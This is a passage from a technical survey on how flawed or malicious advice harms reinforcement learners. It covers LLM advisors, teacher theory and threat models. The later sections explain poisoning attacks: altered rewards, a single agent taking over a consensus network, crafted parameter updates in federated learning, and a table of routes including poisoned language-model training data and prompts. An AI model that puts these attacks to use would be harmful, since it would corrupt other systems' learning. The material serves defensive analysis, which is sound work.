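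Later methods choose among sources differently. *An Optimal Online Method of Selecting Source Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of dividing tries among slot machines with unknown payouts. It mixes in random moves, since old policies would otherwise lead the agent to their old goals, and gradually stops reusing the old policies. *Context-Aware Policy Reuse* (2018) learns which source to follow in each state, so an agent on the small grid could follow one policy east along the top row and another south down the right side. *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015) is meant for agents that have no time to learn a full policy. These agents rely on a library of stored policies, so they are more vulnerable if those policies are bad.

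All of these methods need matching states and actions, or a mapping between them. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Inter-Task Transfer Learning* (2010) extended policy reuse to tasks from different domains.

### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of someone doing the task, usually a list of states and the actions taken in them. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavior cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action. The demonstrator must face the same task or a very similar one, and the learner must see enough of what the demonstrator saw to make sense of the demonstrator's choices.

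In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, write short programs of if-then rules for MiniGrid, a set of small grid puzzles. Running these programs produced the recorded demonstrations. A person watched each program run and described its mistakes to the model, about six times for the hardest puzzle.

To measure the cost of errors, Kadkol and Wong took a program that solved one puzzle perfectly. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door, drop the key and pick up a box in the next room. They replaced one or two of the program's eight sub-skills with random actions and compared two ways of using it:

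- **Copying the moves.** The agent trained its Q-network on the demonstrated actions, using successful episodes only.
- **Copying only the values of places.** A network cloned the program and then played the puzzle itself. The agent learned how much reward followed from each situation and gave every action there the same starting value. It therefore began with an idea of which situations were promising but without a preferred move.

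When one sub-skill was faulty, agents that copied the moves started well, fell to almost zero between 500,000 and 1 million steps, and recovered to only 0.4–0.7 by 2 million steps. Agents that copied values started near zero but did not collapse, and most reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. Agents without advice stayed near zero throughout. So a high start followed by a collapse is one sign that an agent has copied a flawed source.

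The program's score depended heavily on which step had the error. When the program chose random moves for picking up the key, it still scored about 0.88 on its own, because it soon picked up the key by chance. When it chose random moves for finding the box, it scored about 0.2, and the learner needed nearly the whole run to catch up. Both kinds of learner also followed the program on some exploratory moves (25% of all moves at first and 2.5% later), so they had help beyond the demonstrations.

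Language models can also produce training data. In *A Study on Learning Knowledge-based Security in Reinforcement Learning*, Lei (2024) used one to enlarge a reinforcement learner's data set and reported significantly better performance than with traditional data augmentation.

### Asking a language model at each step

A language model can also act as an advisor during training, recommending an action for the current state. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) tested this in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, using two small open models, the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The learner had to walk to a named object in BabyAI, a family of grid tasks with written instructions.

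Asking the smaller model for advice at every step, about 3,400 calls in total, lowered the learner's average return from 0.093 to 0.056 because mediocre suggestions kept overriding a policy that was improving. With the larger model, the return was 0.057. A controller that estimated in advance whether a reply was worth requesting made only 75 calls and raised the return to 0.122.

Making the same number of calls at the start of training worked about as well, at 0.117, so the benefit seems to come from a little early advice more than from timing the calls well. In a second task, neither approach beat learning alone. Both models are small and date from 2024, and much stronger ones might give different results.

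In the same work, Shihab and colleagues tested deliberately false advice by replacing some valid replies with plausible wrong actions. The learner checked each reply against its own value estimates and accepted about 47% of the false replies and 65% of the correct ones. When half of the replies were false, switching off this check raised the return slightly, by 0.022 and 0.026 in the two tasks, because the check had been rejecting so many correct replies.

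Bhatta, Dangol and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, worked with a far more accurate advisor. They trained BERT, an older and smaller language model, on 21,500 examples from a path planner, after which it chose the planner's action 99.17% of the time on a 4 × 4 version of the key-and-door puzzle. The agent then drew each action from a mixture:

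$$P_{final} = (1-H)\,P_{model} + H\,P_{agent}$$

H measures the model's uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, estimated from eight slightly different runs of the network. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent succeeded 99.9% of the time, compared with 94.0% with a version that ignored this uncertainty. On an 8 × 8 grid the gap was wider, at 99.7% compared with 72.3%.

Small error rates add up over a long route. If errors are independent, an advisor that is right 99.17% of the time still makes at least one mistake on about 12% of 15-move routes. Bhatta and colleagues used a single random seed, so their results need caution. Their accuracy table also lists 99.17% for the learner without a language model, so that column cannot explain the differences between methods. Because a confident model keeps most of the control, the success rates measure how well the mixture performed and are weak evidence of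 what the agent could do alone.

Learners may tolerate more of a model's mistakes when its advice guides their actions only loosely. *LaGO* (2026) gives the learner a coarse hint about the action, so the model can be less accurate, though its quality still made a substantial difference. *CAMEL* (2025) uses programs written by a language model to narrow the range of actions that simulated robots try. Good programs sped up learning for a hopping robot and a four-legged one, while poor programs neither helped nor hurt significantly.

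### Advice that stays in memory

Persistent advising stores advice and reuses it in the same or similar states, which saves the advisor's time but also repeats any mistakes in the advice. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent learned to play the video game *Kangaroo* almost perfectly on its own. Adding one standing rule, to go up whenever it was on a ladder, made learning much worse. The agent could misapply this rule at every ladder.

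*Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) counts how often stored advice is reused. In Ant, a simulated four-legged robot whose state is a list of 105 numbers, advice was never reused when states had to match exactly. An earlier method, which groups states into clusters and stores one action per cluster, reused advice 141,952 times on average. However, it had only two clusters for all the robot's states, so very different postures could get the same advice.

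Liang and Cruz replaced the clusters with a neural network that compares the last 16 states with those in memory. The agent finds the five closest matches and takes a majority vote, or an average if actions are continuous. When it finds a match, it follows the stored advice 80% of the time at first and less often as training continues. The method improved early learning, but in the continuous tasks unsuitable advice could lower performance later. With a looser standard for similarity, the robot learned faster at first and then failed to converge. Performance also remained sensitive to the errors of an advisor that was right 90% of the time, because the method does not check whether stored advice is good.

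A vote of five offers some protection against random mistakes. If each stored action has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, three or more of the five will be wrong less than 1% of the time. An attacker could get round this by concentrating false advice on similar states, so that all five matches are false.

### How poison could enter

The experiments on reinforcement learners in this section mostly tested the effects of mismatched tasks, random actions and weak advisors. Shihab and colleagues came closest to testing an attack when they inserted false replies, but they did not choose those replies to do as much damage as possible. The attacks below are inferences from how the methods work.

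| Route | Way in | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-task mapping | Altered Q-values, or an altered line in the mapping | One false action pair changes a starting value in every state |
| Policy reuse | A tampered policy in the library | Good results in ordinary episodes earn it control in a rare, dangerous state |
| Demonstrations | Edited or added recordings | Recordings that reach the goal by a poor route pass a filter for success |
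| Language model | Poisoned training data, or false text in the prompt | Confident wrong answers take most of the weight in a mixture like that of Bhatta and colleagues |
| Stored advice | A false reply at the moment of storage | The agent repeats it in similar states until reuse fades |

Policy reuse is the least vulnerable of these to false claims, because the agent judges each source by the reward it earns by using that source. But the running average of that reward reacts slowly if a source changes. Suppose an outside service supplies a policy that earns 0.2 in each of 300 episodes and then nothing. Its average falls to 0.1 only after 300 more episodes. Giving recent episodes more weight would shorten this delay.

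Random errors probably don't simulate a malicious language model well, since it could give good advice most of the time and bad advice where it matters. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes a harder test, though for agents that are themselves language models. A second model sees the agent's situation and the correct solution, and is instructed either to help the agent or to steer it toward a worse choice. The same set-up would work if the agent were a reinforcement learner.

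## Checking whether honest advice already does harm

Before looking for an attacker, a designer should check whether the advice does harm when every advisor is honest. This requires running the same learner alone for comparison. Without that run, the designer can't tell how much of the damage seen in a later attack would have occurred even with honest advice.

### Learning alone as the baseline

The runs with and without advice need the same algorithm, the same number of steps and equally careful tuning. In the Keepaway experiments, a baseline that explored too little exaggerated the benefit of transfer. The learner must also be able to master the task without advice, since advice can't do much visible harm to a learner that already fails.

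Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) met that condition in *Reset & Distill* by choosing 24 simulated robot-arm tasks that an agent can learn from scratch with a success rate close to 1. In 780 experiments, they trained agents on one task and then another without resetting the network, and compared success on the second task with success from scratch. The only outside knowledge was the agent's own earlier training, and it often did harm. Agents that had first learned a task called "sweep-into" failed completely at "push-wall", which is easy to learn from scratch. The same agents did much better on the third task, "window-close", so a general loss of the ability to learn doesn't explain the failure. The researchers' remedy is to start each task with a fresh network and then copy the result into a second network.

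The same kind of transfer can help in one task and hurt in another. In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026), a robot that had practised both reaching for a target and pushing learned a sliding task sooner than one starting from scratch. But when the task was to pick up an object near an obstacle, practice at reaching slowed learning. The robot took about 1.5–1.6 million steps to reach 70% success, against 1.3 million from scratch. These figures are read from learning curves, so the gap is approximate.

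Averages can hide how often advice does harm. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) counts the runs in which transfer made the policy worse by more than a set margin. The learners worked from fixed records of past steps, with five amounts of data from the target task. Using every source did harm beyond the margin in 18, 20, 21, 17 and 8 of 30 runs. A selective method cut these counts to 3, 8, 8, 2 and 0. With the most data, about five of the 30 selective runs were still slightly worse than learning alone, though none by more than the margin.

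The same work found that more accurate Q-values do not guarantee a better policy. At B in the four-by-four grid, for example, the correct values are 10 for moving east to the goal, 8 for walking into the wall and 6.2 for each of the other two moves. If all four entries are 3 too low, the mean squared error is 9, but the agent still goes east. If only the entry for the wall is wrong, at 10.5, the error is about 1.6, but the agent walks into the wall. A check for harm should therefore measure reward or steps to goal.

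It should also measure them with the advice switched off. Liang and Cruz trained a four-legged robot that could not observe its own forward speed. The robot earned about 2,500 points per episode while an advisor helped it and about 1,400 on its own afterwards.

A third run, using the advice alone, shows whether the learner has improved on its source. When Kadkol and Wong replaced one sub-skill of their program, finding the way to the door, with random moves, the program scored about 0.56 by itself, and the learner it guided scored well above that.

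Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, built the baseline into training. Their agent trains one policy on rewards and a teacher's advice, and another on rewards alone. The teacher's weight is α/(1 + λ), where α is the maximum weight and λ changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \mu\,(J_{guided} - J_{alone})$$

Here J is a policy's estimated total reward, μ sets the size of the adjustment, and λ cannot fall below zero. Suppose α and λ are both 1 and μ is 0.1, so the teacher's weight is 0.5. If the guided policy earns 10 points less than the other policy, λ rises to 2 and the weight falls to 0.33.

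The drawback is that the policy without a teacher collects half of the data. Both policies also train on the same stored experience, including steps taken with the teacher's help, so the policy without a teacher is not quite learning alone. A separate run without any teacher is still worth doing.

### How a well-meant advisor fails

An advisor with a mediocre policy limits any learner that only imitates it. Even a perfect advisor can fail if it sees things the learner can't. Shenfeld and colleagues use a maze called Tiger Door, in which a goal and a trap swap places at random. The advisor sees which is which and walks straight to the goal. The learner can find out only by touching a button, which the advisor never needs to do. A learner that copies the advisor skips the button, picks a side at random at the last fork and succeeds half the time.

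Correcting every departure from the advisor's choice makes this worse, because the detour to the button looks like a mistake. In *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023), the teacher steps in based on the estimated value of what follows, so a student can act differently from its teacher and do better.

Sound advice can also do harm when it is given for the wrong task. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined tasks that coding agents solved without stored memories but failed with them. Some memories resembled the new problem only on the surface. Others led the agents to trust superficial checks, or to apply a familiar method where it violated the task's requirements.

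### A theory of good and bad teachers

In *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings*, Zhan, Bou Ammar and Taylor (2016) worked out when advice should help. Their student has several teachers, none of which needs to be optimal. When it reaches a new state, it asks all of them, takes the majority's action and stores it. The stored actions make up a "grand teacher", and each teacher has to answer only once per state.

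Learning then proceeds in rounds. In round i, the student gives the grand teacher's policy a weight of $\beta_i$ and its own policy the remaining weight. After each round, it improves its own policy using all the data from that round. The weight $\beta_i$ shrinks over time, so the student ends up relying on its own policy.

The theory measures performance by *regret*, the reward an agent has missed by not following the best policy from the start:

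$$\text{Regret}(T) = g^{*}T - R(T)$$

where $g^{*}$ is the best policy's average reward per step and R(T) is what the agent has earned in T steps. The quality of a teacher is the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{regret from following the teacher}}{\text{regret from learning alone}}$$

A perfect teacher has a ρ of 0. Zhan and colleagues define negative transfer up to step T as a ρ above 1. They also derive an upper limit on the student's regret, which is the limit for learning alone multiplied by

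$$1 - \beta + \rho\beta$$

When β = 0.5, a teacher with half the learner's regret lowers the limit by a quarter, and a teacher with twice the learner's regret raises it by half.

The ratio depends on the number of steps, T, which is why good advice can hold back a learner able to surpass its teacher. Suppose a teacher with a fixed policy always earns 0.1 less per step than the best policy, so its regret is 0.1T, while a lone learner's regret grows with the square root of T.

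| Steps | Teacher's regret | Lone learner's regret | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| 16,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 2 |

The teacher's advice helps for the first few thousand steps and then starts to do harm, even though the teacher has not changed. A short experiment would show only the benefit.

The formula describes this trade-off better than it predicts regret. An upper limit can rise without the student's actual regret rising, so a higher limit doesn't prove that a bad teacher does harm. The formula also sets β to the smallest weight the teacher has in any round. In the experiments, the weight halved each round and ended near 0.001, so even a perfect teacher would lower the limit by only about 0.1%.

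Zhan and colleagues also give a test for negative transfer between tasks, based on how much reward a source policy loses when it moves to the new task. The source task's reward appears on both sides of their inequality and cancels, so the test reduces to whether the source policy earns less in the new task than that task's own policy does. This requires running the source policy in the new task, which they acknowledge is usually resource-intensive.

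The experiments tested the method on a combination lock, an 11 × 11 grid with four rooms, and a block-moving puzzle, with ten teachers each time. With optimal teachers, the student matched the best policy. With teachers that recommended random actions or the actions with the lowest Q-values, it learned more slowly than it would have alone but still reached optimal behavior, because the shrinking weight kept the harm from being permanent.

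*Can Q-Learning be Improved with Advice?*, a later paper by Golowich and Moitra (2021), shows that honest errors do the most damage when they undervalue the best action. The learner in this paper receives predicted Q-values before it starts. If the predictions never undervalue the best action, the learner mainly has to check the actions they overvalue. But if they are far too low for the best action and exact for all the others, a learner that trusts them picks the second-best action forever.

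Their remedy is an initial period of exploration. In the simplest case, with one state and A actions, the learner ignores the predictions for a fraction λ of its T steps (a different λ from the one in TGRL). Its regret is then at most about $\sqrt{TA/\lambda}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, however wrong the predictions are. With λ = 0.01, this limit is ten times as high as with λ close to 1, but the learner can gain more from good predictions. The result also covers hostile predictions, but only if they arrive once, before learning begins.

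### How often the advisor is there, and how often it is right

In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) varied two properties of the teacher separately. *Availability* is the chance that the teacher answers at a given step, and *accuracy* is the chance that the answer is right. A wrong answer is always the action with the lowest Q-value in the teacher's table, and the student follows any advice it receives. With both settings at 0.6, the student is given the best action on 36% of steps and the worst on 24%, and chooses for itself on the other 40%.

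The student was a Q-learner on a 10 × 10 grid whose goal moved every ten episodes among five places. Each of its five teachers was trained for one of those places, and the student always consulted the teacher whose goal was closest to the current one. Mesto and Cruz tested five levels of each setting and ran each combination 50 times for 1,000 episodes.

| Availability and accuracy | Average reward | Success |
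|---|---|---|
| No teacher | −15.83 | 18.1% |
| Both 0.2 | −14.85 | 18.1% |
| Both 0.6 | 0.45 | 52.3% |
| Both 1.0 | 9.23 | 85.0% |

(The last row has a problem. An episode can earn at most 10 points, so an 85% success rate should limit the average to 8.5.)

Mesto and Cruz report that advice worked when its accuracy and availability were both at least 0.6, and that below this level the student performed as it did without a teacher. Accuracy mattered more than availability. They tested only levels 0.2 apart, so the true thresholds could lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

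The thresholds are not fully explained, but simple arithmetic accounts for much of the accuracy threshold of 0.6. If a student gets advice at every step, right advice moves it one cell closer to the goal, and wrong advice, which is the worst action, usually moves it one cell farther away. The student therefore gains 0.2 cells per step at 60% accuracy, makes no progress at 50% and loses ground at 40%. If wrong advice were a random choice among the other three moves, one of those would often lead toward the goal too, and the break-even point in open parts of the grid would be 25%. The 0.6 threshold is therefore no guide to advisors that make ordinary mistakes.

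This experiment is also poor at detecting harm. The student already failed more than 80% of the time without a teacher, so even the worst advice in the table could hardly make it fail more often. A task with a fixed goal, which a Q-learner can find alone, would have been a better test.

### Why the students preferred low-reward teachers

A second experiment did use a fixed goal. All five teachers were trained for the same goal but with different rewards, and the student consulted whichever teacher had the highest cumulative reward so far.

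| Teacher | Reward at goal | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | 100 | −0.1 |
| T1 | 10 | −0.01 |
| T2 | 10 | −0.1 |
| T3 | 10 | −1 |
| T4 | 5 | −0.05 |

Students chose T4, the teacher with the lowest goal reward, 93.16% of the time and T0 only 1.49% of the time. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to the selection rule. Most early episodes fail, so a teacher with small step penalties loses less and ends up with a higher total than the others. The student then consults that teacher more often, and the teacher's total grows further once episodes start to succeed.

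That can't be the whole explanation. T4 would lose five points in a failed episode of 100 steps, while T1 would lose only one and also has the larger goal reward. Yet T1, T2 and T3 together received just 5.35% of the choices. The teachers also trained from different starting cells and with different amounts of exploration, so T4 may have learned a better table.

Mesto and Cruz see the preference as a possible safety benefit, since the students appear to favor cautious teachers. The evidence is weak, because all five teachers were heading for the same goal and a small reward doesn't make a route any safer. The summary of results also gives no reward or success rate for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the preference helped or hurt. The experiment does show that a running total can favor an advisor for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice, which matters for any system that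 chooses advisors by track record.

### The ladder that paid too well

*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* describes a case in which sensible advice did harm because of how the agent used it. In a version of the game Kangaroo without enemies, a mother kangaroo has to climb ladders to reach her baby. The researchers advised the agent to go up ladders by raising the Q-value of going up whenever it was on one. They expected it to learn faster, but it began climbing down so that it could go up again.

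The update rule from the small grid explains the loop. Suppose the agent stands at the top of a ladder, where walking on toward the baby is worth 8. Climbing the ladder is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, but the advice sets it to 12. Stepping back down therefore appears to be worth −1 + 0.9 × 12 = 9.8, more than the 8 for walking on. Experience would normally correct the 12, but not if the advice restores it after every update.

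The damage was clearer in some measures than in others. The researchers also checked how many of three expected rules, written by GPT-5, the learned policy satisfied. It satisfied all three with the ladder rule alone and two with the rule plus extra shaping rewards. A policy can go up every ladder, as the rules require, and still waste time going back down, so steps to goal would probably have been a better measure.

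When the game included a monkey that attacks the kangaroo, the lone agent obeyed only one of the four rules, and the fixed ladder rule didn't improve on that. An agent that received advice on request, in the states where it was most uncertain, obeyed three. It obeyed all four when the expert also named the features of the state that justified the advice.

### Telling mismatch, incompetence and malice apart

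Suppose the learner does worse with advice than alone. The advice may suit a different task or a learner with different sensors (mismatch), the advisor may be bad at its own task (incompetence), or someone may want the learner to fail (malice). The following checks narrow this down:

1. **Confirm the harm.** Run the learner with and without advice from the same random seeds, and count the harmful runs as well as averaging them. Continue long enough to see whether a helpful advisor becomes a burden.
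2. **Run the advisor's policy alone in the learner's task.** If it does well, give it only what the learner can observe and run it again. A sharp drop points to the Tiger Door problem.
3. **Run the same policy in the advisor's own task.** A policy for a goal in the top right corner of the small grid is worth 6.2 from S in its own task. In the learner's task it never reaches G and is worth −10.
4. **Find where the errors are.** Replace one part of the advice at a time with a trusted version, the reverse of what Kadkol and Wong did when they damaged one sub-skill at a time. Errors from mismatch should cluster where the two tasks differ. Incompetent advice often sends the agent in circles or back and forth between the same few actions, as some of their model-written programs did.

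| Advisor in its own task | Advisor in the learner's task | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | The way the learner uses the advice, as in Kangaroo |
| Good | Poor | Mismatch |
| Poor | Poor | Incompetence |
| Good | Good when tested, poor during training | A fault in transmission, outdated advice or malice |

A hostile advisor can produce any of these rows by imitating an honest one that is confused or badly trained. The pattern of errors is some evidence of malice. If an advisor makes ten mistakes in a row and each is the worst of three wrong moves, random error is a poor explanation, because picking among the wrong moves at random would give that result only about 1 time in 59,000. But a reversed sign in the advisor's reward would also produce this pattern, as would a mapping that swaps north with south and east with west.

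When the learner has only the advisors' reports, no analysis can settle some cases. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) gives a construction that works with as few as three reporters. Suppose they report −4, 0 and 4, and one of them is faulty. If the faulty one sent the 4, the honest average is −2, and if it sent the −4, the honest average is 2. The reports are identical in both cases. More detailed reports don't help, because a faulty reporter can send exactly what an honest one with unusual data would send. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) proves a related limit. When many machines train one model and the honest ones hold different data, some error remains however long training lasts.

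Both results come from outside reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner has an advantage over a server that only receives reports, because it can try the advice and see what reward follows. Honest advisors learning the same task with tables should also approach the same Q-values, so an advisor that still disagrees late in training is more suspicious than one that disagrees at the start. The learner's results can show only that the advice is wrong for its task, and determining whether someone made it wrong on purpose requires other evidence, such as the advisor's code, its training data and the message logs.

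## Stating who could corrupt the advice, and what it costs

Before choosing a defence, a designer has to decide how capable an attacker the system must withstand. A method that works when one agent in twenty gives obviously false advice may fail when two give false advice that is harder to detect. A threat statement describes the assumed attacker, so that a designer can tell which published results apply.

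### Questions for a threat statement

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its attacker by knowledge, capability and objective. That attacker corrupts the observations of trained policies, but the same three categories can also describe an attacker that corrupts advice during learning. They lead to six questions.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
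|---|---|
| Does the false advice come from an agent or a link? | Digital signatures expose messages altered on the way, but a malicious advisor can sign its own lies |
| What does the attacker know? | If it knows the advisee's Q-values, it can work out how big a lie will change the next move |
| What can it alter, when and by how much? | A false Q-value can do harm for much longer than a false move |
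| How many attackers are there, and where? | The same attacker share does more harm if many agents rely on the attackers' advice |
| Does it want general damage or a particular policy? | A steered agent may still score well, so a fall in reward may not give the attack away |
| Does it have to avoid detection? | An attacker that must stay hidden has to keep its lies small or rare |

*Vulnerability Analysis* compromises randomly chosen agents to avoid exaggerating the damage through a convenient choice of victims. This may understate the danger, because a real attacker would probably target the agents that others consult most. The paper separately measures whether an attack is effective, meaning that it raises the safety cost, and whether it is stealthy, meaning that it leaves the reward largely intact. An operator who watches only the reward could miss a stealthy attack.

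An attacker that wants the learner to adopt a particular policy must be more precise than one that wants general damage, but it may not need to make large changes. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, by Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), studied an attacker that alters a single learner's rewards and the effects of its actions. They derived upper and lower bounds on the attack cost and found that the attacker could teach the learner any policy under mild conditions.

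In the four-by-four grid, the attack can take only a small change to one reward. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to stay at B and walk into the wall forever. Moving to the goal is worth 10, and a bump normally earns −1. If each bump earns x instead, bumping forever is worth x / (1 − 0.9) = 10x, which is more than the goal is worth when x exceeds 1. The attacker therefore has to add just over 2 points to the reward for a bump, and must do so at every bump.

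### One teacher, one student

A student with only one teacher has no other advice to compare. Cheng and Li (2021), in *Poisoning Attack for Inter-agent Transfer Learning*, noted that most earlier work had ignored the reliability of instructions. They treated the poisoning of one teacher's action advice as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker calculates which false advice best serves its aim. The attack significantly affected the student's performance under each of three query models, or ways of asking for advice.

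A few well-placed lies can do more than many random ones, so it makes sense to treat the attack as an optimisation problem. In the small grid, the agent can enter G from only two cells, B and the cell north of G. If a beginner asks at every step and always obeys, a teacher can keep it from ever reaching the goal by lying in those two cells, even if its advice in the other 13 is perfect.

The result depends on when the student asks for advice. If it asks less often in familiar states, as AdHocTD agents do, it will soon make its own choice at B and eventually step into G, so the same lies delay it instead of making it fail completely. A student that asks at random on half its steps would reach G even sooner.

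This attacker needs very little special access, because the student reveals its current state whenever it asks for advice and a competent teacher already knows the task.

### One stubborn agent in a network

In a QD-learning network, one adversarial agent can keep the others from reaching the optimal policy. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) studied a similar network, in which agents average their estimates with their neighbours'. They showed in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* that one adversarial agent can take over this network by skipping the averaging step.

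In the algorithm studied, each agent sees only its own reward but is supposed to maximise the team's average. It therefore estimates the team's reward and the value of each state, and shares the parameters of both estimates. The malicious agent learns from its own reward, shares its estimates like the other agents, and ignores what it receives.

An agent can pull the others toward its own value by refusing to change it. Suppose one of five agents holds the value 10, the other four hold 0, and each repeatedly averages all five values equally. If all five update this way, they settle on 2. If the agent with 10 refuses to update, the others keep drifting toward 10.

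| Rounds of averaging | Honest value, 5 agents | Honest value, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 500 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Adding honest agents slows the takeover but does not prevent it. In the full algorithm, honest agents also learn from their own rewards, which pulls their estimates back. But this effect fades because the learning rate shrinks toward zero while the averaging continues at full strength.

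Figura and colleagues proved that all the agents' estimates converge to the malicious agent's. The honest agents then improve their policies using estimates of its reward as if they were estimates of the team's. The attacker can also make up its reward, so in principle it can steer the network toward any objective that it can express as a reward. The proof assumes one attacker, linear estimates and a network that is connected on average over time.

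The experiment placed five agents in a 6 × 6 grid, each with its own destination, and used neural networks in place of linear estimates. All five learned near-optimal policies within 200 episodes when there was no attacker, but when one of them was an attacker, only the attacker did, and the other four performed poorly. The attacker's reward depended only on its own position and collisions, so the honest agents' estimates no longer gave them a reason to reach their own destinations. Figura and colleagues show the damage as learning curves and don't give a percentage to compare with other attacks.

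The attacker needs no more information than any other member, and it does not have to learn the others' rewards. Each of its messages looks like an ordinary learner's report. A detector that checks messages one at a time would miss the warning sign, which is that the attacker's estimates never move toward those of its neighbours.

*Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu et al., 2021) studied agents that share the intermediate outputs of neural networks. A false message indistinguishable from a real one could severely reduce performance, but it did less harm as the number of honest agents grew.

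### False rewards in a federated system

Federated reinforcement learning trains one shared policy without pooling the agents' data. A server sends the policy to the agents, each agent trains it on private experience, and the server combines the returned parameters, often by averaging them. *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi, 2024) tested an attacker that falsifies one agent's rewards. This reward poisoning of one agent leads to poisoned advice for all the others, because the server combines that agent's parameters into the shared policy.

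The corrupted agent may be a willing attacker or a victim. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) gives the example of someone who buys a device that takes part in a federated reinforcement learning system, then feeds false signals to its sensors.

The attack has a budget, ε, which here limits the total change to a sequence of rewards and has nothing to do with privacy:

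$$\lVert \hat{R} - R \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

R is the list of true rewards, $\hat{R}$ is the falsified list, and the bars denote Euclidean distance. An attacker that spreads its changes evenly over 100 rewards can alter each by at most 0.1 when ε = 1 and by at most 10 when ε = 100.

The damage depended heavily on this budget. With ε = 1, one attacker could harm groups of at most three or four agents, depending on the task, so it made up 25–33% of the largest groups it could harm. With ε = 100, a single attacker harmed a group of 100. In Cart-Pole, where every step earns 1 point, spreading that budget evenly over a sequence of 100 rewards would change each one to −9. Anyone who saw those rewards would notice, but the server in a federated system receives only parameters.

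Ma and colleagues also tried random false rewards with the same budget. These had little effect on agents using PPO, a common policy-learning algorithm, while the calculated false rewards did significant harm. A designer who tests a system only with random errors may therefore badly underestimate the damage a deliberate attack could do.

Most of these experiments used plain averaging, so they measure damage to an undefended system. A defence that gave less weight to unreliable agents reduced the harm in three simpler tasks but failed in HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot learns to run.

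Ma and colleagues also measured success according to the attacker's aim. When the aim was general damage, they used the shared policy's average reward. When the attacker wanted a particular policy, they measured how closely the learned policy matched it, for example by the proportion of actions that were the attacker's choice. The attack worked for both aims.

The three attacks above exploit different kinds of trust. Cheng and Li's student relies on one source, Figura's agents assume that everyone else is averaging too, and Ma's server assumes that private training used real rewards. Limiting the number of messages would help the student but do little for the server, because one set of parameters from each agent per round is enough to spread the harm.

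### What extra knowledge is worth

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much an attacker gains by knowing more. Their attackers controlled 9 of 30 agents and sent the server false parameter updates. The attackers tried to change the direction of the combined update, since a defence may notice one that is merely too large.

The server used FedPG-BR, a combining rule designed to resist malicious agents. Without an attack, the learned policy scored 500 in Cart-Pole.

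| What the attacker knew | Score in Cart-Pole |
|---|---|
| The combining rule and every agent's update | 101.4 |
| The combining rule and the malicious agents' own updates | 242.6 |

The less informed attacker still did about 65% as much damage, so keeping honest updates secret helps but is far from sufficient. Both attackers knew the combining rule, a requirement that Fang and colleagues name as a limitation of their attack. Attacks that began halfway through training also worked against the robust rules they tested, so good behavior early on does not prove that an agent is safe.

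Their own defence trains a separate policy in each of five groups of agents and has the policies vote on each action. It restored the score to 500 with nine malicious agents. However, the accompanying proof shows that five votes protect an action from at most two malicious agents, and only if all five policies chose that action before the attack. A threat statement should therefore specify whether its limit on attackers comes from a proof or an experiment.

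Researchers disagree about which kinds of access are realistic. Fang and colleagues exclude attacks on rewards and environments as often impractical, while Ma and colleagues call such attacks practical and easy to carry out. The answer depends largely on what the attacker controls. Someone who runs an agent's software doesn't need to falsify rewards, because sending false parameters is more direct. If 99 honest agents each send 1 for some parameter, one attacker can bring a plain average to −1 by sending −199.

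False rewards are more useful to an attacker who can access a sensor but not the program. But the attack by Ma and colleagues requires more than sensor access, because it calculates each false reward from the agent's own model and data. For some learners, it also trains a second value estimate on the true rewards.

Lei also considers access to environmental signals impractical and proposes an attack from inside the group. The malicious agent poisons the advice it shares, using only information it already receives by cooperating. Lei argues that such attacks affect training more directly and can do more damage than outside tampering. This attacker is probably the more useful one to plan for in a system built on advice.

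### Why privacy noise can shelter false advice

How much a liar can exploit privacy noise depends on the detector. Suppose the advisee uses past reports to set a reference value for each entry, and rejects any new report that differs from it by more than a threshold τ. At B, the reference values are 10 for moving to the goal and 8 for walking into the wall. Honest reports differ from these values by at most 0.5, so the designer sets τ to 0.5.

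The worst an attacker can then report is 9.5 for the goal and 8.5 for the wall. An advisee that accepted both numbers would still go to the goal.

Now let honest advisors add Laplace noise of scale b. The noise exceeds a size t, in either direction, with probability $e^{-t/b}$. To reject no more than a fraction p of honest values, the designer can raise the threshold to

$$\tau' = \tau + b\,\ln(1/p)$$

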